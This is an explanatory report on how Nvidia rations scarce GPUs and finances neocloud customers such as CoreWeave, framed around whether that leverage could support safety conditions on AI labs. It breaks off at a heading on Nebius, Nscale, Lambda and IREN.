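# Nvidia's allocation of scarce GPUs and its stakes in the AI companies that buy them

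## How Nvidia's chips reach AI labs and why they run short

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that AI companies use to train and run large models. It first became known for video game GPUs and still sells them, but data centers brought in 93% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Buyers want more GPUs than Nvidia can deliver, so it has to allocate them, deciding who receives them, how many and when. Nvidia has also become a large investor in the companies that use its chips, and it has promised to cover some of their rent if they cannot pay.

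Nvidia's allocation of scarce GPUs and its stakes in AI labs both affect whether it could hold a lab to safety terms. (A lab here is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Mistral.) Nvidia could in principle refuse chips to a lab that skipped a safety test, but it could also lose money whenever a lab slowed down. Which matters more depends on contracts and finance, and those depend on how chips get from the factory to the lab.

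Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is filling the post for now. Kress told investors that Nvidia's commitment to its customers would not change. But Kerravala (2026) observed in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company has yet to show who will set its direction. Huang's statements about customers are evidence only of Nvidia's past policy.

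### Why a training run needs a cluster

A GPU performs thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once. This suits neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The model makes predictions on a batch of text or other data, software measures the error, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. A frontier model does not fit into one GPU's memory, and even if it did, a run that occupies 20,000 GPUs for three months would take a single GPU about 5,000 years.

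A GPU cluster is a large group of GPUs on a network fast enough for them to share one computation. Each GPU handles part of the data or part of the model, and the GPUs exchange results repeatedly, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a widely read account of that year's shortage, relied mostly on unnamed executives and engineers. It describes startups that would train language models only on GPUs connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network that Nvidia also sells. Pascal thought Oracle's Ethernet network might be 15 to 20% slower for training large models. A lab that assembled a frontier cluster from small, assorted batches of chips in different places would therefore train more slowly. It needs many matching GPUs, in one location or a few, at about the same date.

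The number of GPUs that AI labs need has grown quickly. Pascal estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Falcon-40B, a smaller open model, needed 384. Nvidia now sells whole racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work as a unit. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives a figure of about 1.5 million GPUs per hardware generation for an Ohio campus where OpenAI is to lease data centers. The campus will open in phases from fiscal 2029, and OpenAI need not use all of it for one training run, but the figure gives a rough idea of the size of the orders now competing for supply.

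### From Nvidia's suppliers to the lab

Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no chip factories. It commits money to other companies, often years ahead, so that they will reserve capacity and buy materials. Some of these agreements allow Nvidia to cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, so it may not have to pay the full amount it has committed.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, first forms the GPU's circuits on silicon wafers. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, separately produce high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked thin memory chips that supply data to a GPU far faster than ordinary memory can. In the next stage, called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the GPU and several memory stacks close together on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS. Once the packages are tested, a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro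 or Quanta builds them into servers or racks, which a cloud company installs in a data center. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, a giant such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or a neocloud, a newer firm such as CoreWeave or Nebius whose main business is renting out GPUs. AI labs usually rent the GPUs from these cloud companies.

Supply is slow to rise when orders surge. Pascal heard in a conversation that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready for sale, but could not confirm the estimate. Pascal also guessed that chip designers reserve factory space at TSMC a year or more ahead. Getting the GPUs delivered and running then took more time. A startup that ordered 5,000 GPUs in 2023 might have had 2,000 to 4,000 of them running after four or five months and the rest after about six. This final step has since become shorter for the biggest buyers. According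 to Kerravala, hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation needed.

Those delays apply to existing production lines. A new memory plant or packaging line needs a building, specialized machines and a long period of trial production before it produces much. Each GPU also needs memory, so extra wafers don't increase output while memory is short. Nvidia has little finished stock to draw on. In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) valued its finished goods at $6.9 billion, less than four weeks of sales at cost. Its stock of raw materials had tripled in six months, to $11.3 billion, while finished goods had fallen.

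The supply of Nvidia's GPUs is growing fast. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, although part of such a rise can come from selling more expensive products as well as selling more of them. Because the growth in supply comes from orders Nvidia placed long before, a decision this winter to make more GPUs would do little for a lab that wants to start training in the spring. That lab could get chips quickly only if it received ones that would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

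### Which input is short

Packaging was the tightest stage of production in 2023. A retired semiconductor professional told Pascal that TSMC could start enough wafers but that its CoWoS packaging limited output. The same person thought Nvidia had by then taken so much of that capacity that AMD, its main rival in GPUs, might have struggled to expand. A researcher in the same account pointed to high-bandwidth memory, which is very hard to make, so packaging was probably not the only constraint even then.

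By August 2026 the supply pressure had moved to memory. Nvidia's commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. The CFO commentary attributes the increase primarily to memory, and the quarterly filing also mentions manufacturing facilities. Of that total, $267 billion falls before the end of January 2029. Other evidence also suggests a shortage, which the commitments alone would not prove because a buyer may sign early to fix a price. Nvidia said that high memory and system prices had held back sales of consumer PCs. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reported that Kress told investors on 26 August that supply would probably remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028.

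Packaging still needs investment too. The highlights of Nvidia's November results include plans to expand capacity with Amkor and Siliconware, which package chips, and with Ibiden and Unimicron, which make the boards underneath the chips (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026).

A second shortage, outside the chip industry, is of the buildings and large amounts of electricity that finished racks need. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 had already raised the issue of whether data centers, energy and capital would be available for its customers' expansion. By August the company was calling land, power and "shell", meaning the building before the computers go in, the next critical phase. It added that many cloud companies and model makers were growing faster than their credit could support. A lab that has been promised chips may therefore still be unable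 to sign a twenty-year lease, and Nvidia, which has a strong balance sheet, can use its own money to solve that problem.

### Direct customers and end users

Nvidia's direct customers are the companies it invoices, including server makers, distributors, cloud companies and system integrators. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through one of these. Nvidia lists AI model makers in both groups, and the same lab may be a direct customer for one cluster and rent capacity in another.

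In 2023, AI companies usually got Nvidia's chips indirectly. According to Pascal, startups seldom bought from server makers; CoreWeave and similar firms bought the servers and rented them out. Even a buyer who negotiated with Nvidia for Nvidia's own server sent the purchase order to a server maker. Leading AI labs still get capacity indirectly. In its November results, Nvidia described Anthropic as gaining access to more Nvidia capacity "through cloud providers", even though Nvidia's engineers work with Anthropic on the design of future chips.

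The company Nvidia bills for its chips can be in a different country from the end customer. Companies with headquarters in Taiwan, home to several large server makers, accounted for $27 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, or 28% of the total. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 that 76% of its data center revenue from customers based in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

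This matters for a safety condition, meaning a term that makes chips or money depend on how a lab tests, secures or limits a training run or a model. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. Suppose Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to a neocloud, which rents to a lab. If Nvidia writes a safety condition into its sales contract, the lab hasn't agreed to it. The server maker would have to impose the condition on the neocloud, and the neocloud on the lab. If the lab then broke it, normally only the neocloud would have a claim, and it might prefer not to pursue it because it depends on the lab's rent. Nvidia could threaten to withhold the neocloud's next shipment, but that would also hurt the neocloud's other tenants.

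Most customers pay shortly after delivery, though some with strong credit get between 90 days and a year to pay. Once the racks are running and the customer has paid, Nvidia has nothing left to withhold on that order, so its leverage over the buyer comes from the next order.

A lab can avoid the chain by contracting directly with Nvidia when it buys its own hardware or when Nvidia provides something besides chips.

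### Nvidia's size and its largest customers

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centers supplied $107.6 billion of that revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week. Its commitments have also kept rising. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put them at $390 billion, and at $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. Kress said in November that the supply agreements now run to the end of the decade.

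Nvidia divides its data center buyers into two groups: hyperscalers, and everyone else, including neoclouds, industrial firms, other enterprises and governments. In the July quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion and the second group for $40.3 billion. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Kress expected the second group to make up roughly half of the business and presented this as a sign that Nvidia no longer depends on a handful of giants. However, Nvidia says hyperscalers renting from neoclouds helped drive the second group's growth, so some of the chips counted there serve hyperscalers. Neither figure separates out the AI labs, which rent from both hyperscalers and neoclouds.

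Nvidia relies on a few direct customers for much of its revenue. One accounted for 16% of revenue in the July quarter, and over the half-year three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%. Five companies accounted for 70% of what customers owed Nvidia at the end of July. Nvidia does not name these customers, and the percentages cover only the companies it invoices. A server maker with a 16% share may be selling racks to several cloud providers, and a lab that rents from those providers would not appear at all, however many GPUs it used. The figures therefore can't be used to work out how much revenue Nvidia would risk by refusing a particular lab.

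### Chips and credit

Nvidia can influence a lab through its allocation of chips and through its stakes in AI companies. Allocation is the older method. It gives Nvidia influence only while orders exceed supply, and it usually affects the lab indirectly, through a cloud company. It applies only to future deliveries, not to the installed base, which is the chips that customers already have running.

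The other is money and credit. Nvidia buys equity stakes in AI companies. It also gives guarantees, which commit it to paying a landlord or lender if the tenant or borrower defaults, and capacity backstops, which commit it to buying computing capacity that a neocloud cannot sell to others. When the recipient spends the money on Nvidia's own products, this is circular financing. Nvidia can direct finance to a particular lab, as it did with the August 2026 guarantees for leases by an affiliate of OpenAI, and the arrangement can last for decades after a chip shortage ends. But finance exposes Nvidia to the lab's fortunes in a way that a sale does not. Nvidia owes the landlord if a tenant whose lease it has guaranteed stops paying, whereas during a shortage it can offer the chips it refuses one customer to the next buyer in the queue.

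## Working out who gets chips first

Between 2024 and 2026, Jensen Huang several times described Nvidia's chip allocation as neutral, close to a queue. Buyers and reporters say Nvidia uses more discretion than that. If Nvidia filled orders by date, it would have to break its own rule to favor a lab that accepted safety terms, but if it already picks among customers for commercial reasons, it would only be adding another reason.

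### What Nvidia has said

Huang told investors on 21 February 2024 that "we allocate fairly" and that Nvidia tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily", but he did not define fairness. *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (Robison, 2024) reports him saying that cloud companies knew Nvidia's product plans and had the best information it could give them on how many chips they would get and when.

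Avoiding unnecessary allocation probably meant not sending chips to buyers who could not yet switch them on. Nvidia was already worried about this around Christmas 2023. Gardizy and Liu report in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Is on Top of the World* that Huang called a series of meetings at that time about whether the biggest customers would run out of data center space. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported that Nvidia's managers then began asking the large cloud companies whether they had enough space and power.

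By July 2025 Huang's answer was shorter. Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips* reported that when he was asked on a podcast how he handled requests from the three men, he said they should place a purchase order and "That's it".

Nvidia's claim that it serves customers first come, first served, and not by highest bid, dates from April 2026. Liang's DIGITIMES article, *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*, credits an interview that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang*. In the transcript, Huang says of selling to the highest bidder, "We never do that," but he adds conditions to the first-come rule. Nvidia and the customer first work out a forecast, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build, but the customer gets a place in line only by placing an order. Nvidia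 then fills orders "first in, first out", though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data center is not ready or some other component is missing. Huang described this as a way to keep Nvidia's own output moving.

Nvidia's stated rule is a queue with an exception based on readiness, and Nvidia decides when the exception applies. Huang was still describing the exception in Berlin on 22 October 2026. The analyst Nick Patience, who was there, recalled him saying that if a site is delayed, the computing equipment gets shipped somewhere else.

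Huang had a commercial reason to make the rule sound neutral. Robison pointed out that customers who suspect favoritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi called Huang an unreliable narrator who was promoting Nvidia's interests.

### What buyers and reporters describe

The most detailed account of Nvidia's practice is Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, which dates from August 2023 and is partly speculation. Pascal wrote that Nvidia set an allocation for each cloud company but would add to it for an end user it liked. If Microsoft's cloud, Azure, asked for 10,000 H100s for general use, they came out of its normal allocation. If it asked for 10,000 for Inflection, a startup in which Nvidia had invested, Nvidia might supply them in addition to that allocation. Nvidia therefore wanted to know who the end user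 was, and it preferred famous names and startups with strong pedigrees. It also gave larger allocations to buyers who committed to bigger deals, paid more up front and looked like a low risk, which presumably helped companies with a long record of buying from Nvidia. Pascal's informants included executives at smaller cloud companies, who knew about their own dealings with Nvidia but not everyone else's.

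Huang's rule and Pascal's account may both be accurate. Nvidia could have changed its practice in the three years between them. It could also favor some customers at the forecasting stage, before any purchase order exists, and then fill the orders strictly by date. A large upfront payment also works rather like a bid, even when the price per chip stays the same.

Early access to a new generation of chips is a more visible favor. In April 2024 Huang personally delivered the first server with H200 chips to OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). One server is no use for training a frontier model, so this was mostly a gesture. Whole racks matter more, but even they take time to produce results. Microsoft had Nvidia's GB200 racks running in October 2024, but OpenAI did not release a model trained even partly on them until December 2025, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). Getting chips a few weeks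 early may matter less than how quickly a lab can get a full cluster working.

Customers have also appealed to Huang in person. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that he and Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner in Palo Alto and asked him to take their money. Huang told Patel that the dinner was real and the begging was not: they only had to place an order. Neither version shows that an appeal moved anyone up the line. But some large customers seem to think Huang's goodwill is worth having. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Amazon and Google tell Huang before they announce new AI chips of their own, so as not to surprise him. (Whether Nvidia punishes buyers who use rival chips is a matter for competition law.)

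### The chips meant for Tesla

Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, the social network X and the AI lab xAI, also redirected deliveries among his companies. CNBC reported in June 2024, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100s slated for Tesla, and that Tesla was to receive a similar number from X's later orders in exchange. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Fortune wrote that Musk risked angering Tesla's shareholders by giving xAI chips that should have gone to training Tesla's self-driving software, and that this partly explained how xAI got 100,000 H100s running in three months.

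The buyer redirected the delivery, and Nvidia went along with it. Musk didn't have to outbid Tesla or persuade Nvidia that xAI deserved priority, because he controlled both companies' places in the queue. His defense also fits Nvidia's readiness exception, since the chips went to a site that could use them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia favored Musk, and better evidence that the name on an order can differ from the company that ends up with the chips. A safety condition that applied only to the lab named in the original order would not have covered xAI.

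### Huang's role and his return

Dylan Patel, Doug and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) that Huang had about 60 direct reports and made all the big decisions himself. Ian Buck, who runs the data center business, often took charge while Huang traveled. The article does not describe how the two divided allocation decisions, but it suggests that a dispute between two large customers would have ended up with Huang.

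Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Kerravala reported that Harvey Jones, the board's chair, attributed the resignation to the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Nvidia did not say in its announcement who would decide on allocation while Kress filled in. On 17 November, Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.

But Huang was back by late November, about two weeks after leaving, so Kress was in charge only briefly. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* says that President Trump orchestrated the return. At the end of the month, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* said Huang had always closely watched how chips were divided among cloud customers, and predicted that this task would become more important. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de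 ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of that report, adds that Huang has to preserve cloud providers that are loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's in-house AI chips, called TPUs.

Huang is therefore the person most likely to settle a hard case today, though all his quoted statements about the rule predate his return. His two-week absence also showed how fragile an informal promise would be. A lab or government that had relied on his word about safety would have had to find out on 12 November whether Kress felt bound by it.

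### Why ration instead of raising the price

In a textbook market, a seller that runs short raises its price to the market-clearing level, where buyers want only as many units as it has. Nvidia charges a lot, and its gross margin in the July quarter was 75%, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. But its queue of unfilled orders means that its price is still below the market-clearing level. Pascal thought in 2023 that Nvidia was raising prices to some extent but still allocating chips to the buyers it preferred.

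Huang explained to Patel that he wanted Nvidia to be dependable. A cloud company plans a data center years ahead and designs it around particular racks, and its customers write software for Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia could raise the price after they had made those investments, they would have good reason to buy their next chips from someone else. By keeping to a quoted price, Nvidia gives up some revenue now to protect later sales. It relies on similar trust with its own main supplier, TSMC, which Huang said it had worked with for nearly 30 years without a legal contract.

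The promise covers only the price that Nvidia has quoted, but cloud companies buy finished servers, whose prices also include other parts. Liu reported in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that scarce memory and other components had quickly pushed up the prices of Nvidia AI servers, making it harder for cloud companies to budget. Le Fil IA also ran a headline that server makers expected prices of Nvidia's AI chips to rise by about 17%. Raising prices for new orders because memory costs more is different from auctioning chips that a customer has already ordered, but the customer still pays more.

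Nvidia also has reason not to let the richest buyers buy all the chips. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* reported that Nvidia increasingly depends on a few buyers and that some of them may cut back. Several of the largest design their own AI chips. Spreading chips more widely keeps other customers in business, which helps explain the support for smaller clouds that Gardizy describes in *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft*.

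Antitrust law is a weaker reason to ration chips instead of raising prices. A dominant company in the United States can generally charge a high price legally, though European law can treat an excessive price as an abuse. A sharp increase during a shortage would attract regulators anywhere. Rationing is also legally risky, because a dominant seller that chooses among customers may have to explain its choices. A queue is easier to defend than an auction or a private list of favorites.

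Rationing is known to make buyers exaggerate their orders. If a supplier cuts every order by a third, a company that needs 100 units will ask for 150. One cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity itself was causing companies to hoard GPUs. Requiring purchase orders, upfront payment and a ready site makes inflated orders expensive.

### A shortage of 50 units

Suppose Nvidia has 100 racks to deliver this quarter at a list price of $1 million each, and three buyers want 150 between them. (The figures are invented.) A neocloud ordered 50 in January, has a site ready and would pay up to $1.1 million a rack. A hyperscaler ordered 60 in February and would pay up to $1.5 million, but its building is late. A lab ordered 40 in March, has a site ready and would pay up to $1.3 million.

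| Rule | Neocloud (wants 50) | Hyperscaler (wants 60) | Lab (wants 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue by order date | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Queue, but ready sites first | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Auction | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Under a strict queue the lab gets nothing, because the two earlier orders use up the supply. If ready sites go first, the neocloud and the lab take 90 racks, and the last 10 go to the hyperscaler, where they wait until its building is ready. In an auction the price rises to just above $1.1 million, where the neocloud drops out and the other two buyers want exactly 100 racks between them. Nvidia then earns a little over $110 million, instead of the $100 million it would earn at its list price.

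The second row shows the rule Huang described to Patel. Under that rule, the lab pays $40 million for racks worth up to $52 million to it, so it would lose up to $12 million of value if Nvidia refused to supply it and it had no alternative. Nvidia would lose no revenue if the hyperscaler took those 40 racks early. Rationing below the clearing price therefore makes a place in the queue valuable, and Nvidia could attach a condition to that place.

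The second row would also look like favoritism to anyone who saw only the order dates, since the lab ordered last and received everything. And Nvidia can affect who is ready. If it guaranteed the lease on the hyperscaler's next building, that company might be first in line next time under the same rule.

### Testing a claim of favoritism

A fair test compares two buyers of the same product, starting with the dates of their firm orders, because companies often announce deals long before they place an order. If the later order arrived first, the earlier buyer may not have been able to use the chips on that date. Its building needed power, cooling and network equipment, and under Nvidia's own rule a half-finished site would explain the delay. The test should also compare price, including deposits and payment terms, since a buyer that paid more up front may have bought earlier delivery. Any remaining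 gap is a possible sign of favoritism. A single gap could be an accident of scheduling, but that would be a much less convincing explanation if companies that Nvidia part-owns repeatedly got their chips sooner over many deliveries.

Outsiders can see little of how Nvidia decides who gets chips first. Cloud companies announce when new chips become available, and building permits, satellite pictures and utility filings give a rough idea of when a site is ready. Journalists sometimes learn prices. Order dates, the prices in individual contracts and Nvidia's judgment of whether a site was ready normally stay private, though a regulator or a court could demand them.

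The 2023 launch of the H100 shows the limits of public information. Pascal put CoreWeave first among the clouds and presumed that Nvidia had given it an earlier allocation, partly because Nvidia was an investor. Azure announced a preview on 13 March, Oracle announced limited availability on 21 March, and Google began a private preview on 10 May. That order fits a preference for CoreWeave and some reluctance to supply Google, which makes its own AI chips. But these dates only show when services opened. Outsiders don't know when each company ordered, what it paid or when its data centers were ready, and Google might have ordered later or tested for longer. The sequence is a good reason to ask Nvidia for its records, but it cannot show bias by itself.

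### Whether chips are still short

New chips and rented ones are separate markets, so one can be short of supply while the other isn't. In late August 2025 Huang told investors about a "buzz" that the H100 and H200 had sold out. Only weeks earlier, he had offered spare chips of that generation to anyone who called. On 2 September Nvidia denied it was short of either. The company said its cloud partners could rent out every one they had online, but it could still fill new orders. Both statements could be true because a newly ordered GPU takes months to become capacity that someone can rent, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) argued that they contradicted each other.

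By the spring of 2026 both markets looked tight. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April, though he also said that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years. Fortune (2026) reported that GPUs were scarce even for Nvidia's own researchers. Dwarkesh Patel also interviewed Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis about why an H100 was worth more than it had been three years before, which is unusual for hardware that newer models have overtaken. In August Morningstar took high rental prices as a sign that chip supply was still limiting AI labs. Nvidia assumed limited supply when it forecast 70% growth for fiscal 2028, and in November it raised the forecast to about 75%.

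Other evidence from November points the opposite way. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for some major cloud providers, while an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was headed to the company. Tangermann also repeated speculation that Nvidia had kept prices artificially high as supply grew, but gave no delivery figures to confirm or refute it. Around the end of the month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Investors had begun to worry about a glut, according to The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry*.

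Nvidia's forecast extends more than a year ahead, but the company has an interest in strong demand. Rental rates respond within weeks, but a few weeks of falling rates may not last. Most likely, the newest racks are still scarce while other capacity is becoming easier to get. A lab that Nvidia refused in April would have struggled to find a large cluster elsewhere. In December, it might find a cloud company with spare servers, but a cluster big enough for a frontier training run would still be hard to find.

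## How Nvidia built up the neoclouds

Neoclouds were mostly small before 2023. Nvidia helped several of them grow by renting capacity from them, buying their shares and, later, promising to pay for capacity they couldn't sell to other customers.

### Why Nvidia wanted more cloud companies

The hyperscalers are Nvidia's biggest buyers and also its competitors. Google has designed its own AI chips for about a decade, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Whenever a hyperscaler persuades a customer to use these chips, Nvidia loses a possible sale. A neocloud usually has no chip designers, so it will keep needing an outside supplier.

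Nvidia and the hyperscalers also disagreed about who should deal with the customer. In March 2023 Nvidia announced its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. It planned to rent capacity back from cloud companies that had bought its GPUs, then sell that capacity to businesses along with its own software. Oracle, Microsoft and Google agreed to take part, but Amazon held out until November. A hyperscaler that joined risked losing its customers to Nvidia and being left to supply the capacity. Small cloud companies with unused space had much less to lose and welcomed the rental income.

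In its August 2026 commentary, Nvidia said its partnerships with neoclouds, which it calls "AI clouds", would serve startups, model builders, research organizations and governments. It also said it would favor sites where demand could support several generations of its products, which is a commercial aim.

### CoreWeave's early years with Nvidia

CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that began as a cryptocurrency miner, is the best documented case because it has sold shares to the public. In April 2023 it signed a master services agreement under which Nvidia can order cloud services from it. Nvidia also bought CoreWeave shares that year, for about $100 million according to press reports. CoreWeave's March 2025 *Prospectus* reported that Nvidia had paid it about $320 million for services by the end of 2024. That equals about 15% of CoreWeave's revenue for 2023 and 2024 combined.

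CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, though it lost $863 million that year. By then it was running more than 250,000 GPUs, all designed by Nvidia, in 32 data centers. CoreWeave said its customers' contracts specified Nvidia GPUs, so it could not simply have switched to AMD.

CoreWeave used early access to new chips as a selling point. It told investors it had been among the first to run large clusters of H100s and H200s, and the first cloud company to make Nvidia's GB200 racks generally available. It also said it could put new chips into service as little as two weeks after a server maker delivered them. Nvidia may have favored a company it partly owned, but under the readiness rule that Huang later described, a buyer that fast would often go first anyway.

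Any priority CoreWeave received was informal. It had no long-term contracts guaranteeing supply and bought equipment through individual purchase orders, often at short notice. It warned investors that its suppliers did not have to keep filling its orders and could raise prices quickly. Nvidia therefore had strong influence over CoreWeave's growth, though it owned little of the company.

### Borrowing against GPUs

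CoreWeave borrowed most of the money for this equipment, using the GPUs as security, because its revenue and Nvidia's investment could not have covered it all. In July 2023 one of its subsidiaries arranged a $2.3 billion loan led by two investment firms, Blackstone and Magnetar. Magnetar was also a major CoreWeave shareholder. A $7.6 billion loan followed in May 2024.

In a typical loan of this kind, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to buy the servers for particular customer contracts. The subsidiary borrows in stages as it buys them. Under the 2024 loan, lenders cap each advance at a percentage of the servers' purchase price after depreciation, based on the customer's credit rating. They also charge a higher interest rate if the customer's credit is weaker. If the subsidiary fails to repay, the lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns and on the subsidiary itself.

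CoreWeave's borrowing has become much cheaper. The table below shows the effective rates, which include fees as well as interest, from its filing for the quarter that ended in March (CoreWeave, 2026).

| Loan agreed | Maximum size | Interest above the benchmark rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 9.6 points | 15% |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 6 to 13 points | 11% |
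| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | 4.25 points | 9% |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points on the floating-rate part | 7% |

Nvidia's support may have reassured CoreWeave's lenders, but the cost of borrowing had already fallen between the first two loans, before Nvidia promised to buy unsold capacity. CoreWeave's growing track record and better-known customers probably also helped lower it.

At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave owed $25.1 billion. It had to repay $6.1 billion of that by the end of the year and another $5.7 billion in 2027. CoreWeave has to earn enough from each generation of Nvidia servers before the next one makes it much less valuable. This looked easy in August, when Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave was renting out Nvidia's newest chips at record prices and older ones at prices last seen years before. If the fall in rental rates reported in late November lasts,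 lenders may want better terms.

### The backstop and the $2 billion investment

On 15 September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a new order under the 2023 services agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion. Under this capacity backstop, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The obligation runs until 13 April 2032. Verdict, a business news site, reported that it depends on CoreWeave meeting standards for delivery and availability.

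The backstop makes more sense as support for CoreWeave's credit than as a guarantee that computing capacity will be in place when needed, which is how Nvidia described it. Nvidia promised to take the capacity CoreWeave has left over, and CoreWeave will have the most left over when demand is weak. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for a minimum amount whether they use it or not. When those contracts end, CoreWeave has to find new customers, and the backstop lets it show lenders that Nvidia will pay for the capacity in the meantime.

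The backstop is weaker protection if CoreWeave fails. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a clause that lets either side end the services agreement, or any order under it, if the other enters insolvency proceedings and a court does not dismiss them within 90 days. American bankruptcy law often prevents companies from enforcing clauses like this, so Nvidia might still have to pay, but a lender could not be sure of that in advance.

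In January 2026 Nvidia bought another 22.9 million shares from CoreWeave at $87.20 each, for $2 billion in cash. This nearly doubled its holding to 47.2 million shares, worth about $4.1 billion at that price. A related agreement covered future construction. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, wrote in *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA* that the companies intended to use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land, power and buildings faster. The goal was to build data centers with a total electricity supply of more than 5 gigawatts by 2030. CoreWeave was using 0.36 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

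Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave gives it little formal control. In April 2026 it held 10.66% of CoreWeave's Class A shares but only 3.27% of the votes, because the founders own Class B shares with ten votes each. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, had almost 39% of the votes. The proxy statement lists no right for Nvidia to nominate a director, although Magnetar once had that right. Fortune put Nvidia's stake at close to 13% in August, which could reflect later purchases or a different way of counting. Even at 13%, Nvidia could not outvote the founders on which tenants CoreWeave accepts.

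### Following the money

Suppose that a lab wants to rent a cluster for five years and that the servers cost $8 billion. (These figures are invented, but the steps follow the CoreWeave arrangements.)

1. Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in a neocloud.
2. The neocloud puts that money into a subsidiary, which borrows another $6 billion against the servers.
3. The subsidiary pays $8 billion to a server maker, which pays Nvidia $6 billion for GPUs and networking equipment.
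4. The lab pays rent, and the subsidiary uses it to pay for electricity and the building and to repay the lenders.
5. If the lab leaves and nobody else rents the cluster, Nvidia pays for the empty capacity under its backstop.

By the third step Nvidia has received three times what it invested. At its gross margin of about 75%, the sale earns it $4.5 billion before operating costs and tax, so it would still be $2.5 billion ahead if the shares it bought became worthless. This is circular financing, but most of the money comes from the lenders. CoreWeave's actual debts are more than nine times the sum of Nvidia's payments for services and its January share purchase.

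Nvidia gains that $4.5 billion only if the investment leads to a sale it would not otherwise have made. During a shortage, another buyer would probably have taken the same chips, so the investment mainly changes which company gets them, and Nvidia benefits from a stronger neocloud that will buy more later. When chips are plentiful, the investment can create a sale, but the neocloud is also most likely to end up with racks it cannot rent out.

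Each participant risks something different. The neocloud's shareholders lose first if rents fall, because lenders are repaid before them. The lenders may have to seize old GPUs and find another operator for them. Nvidia could lose its shares and have to pay under the backstop, and it might lose a future customer. The lab has committed to years of rent. If it paused a training run over safety concerns, it would normally still have to pay under a take-or-pay contract, so the pause alone would cost the neocloud and Nvidia nothing. They would lose money if the pause lasted so long that the lab could not pay, or if the lab decided not to rent the next cluster.

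### Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN

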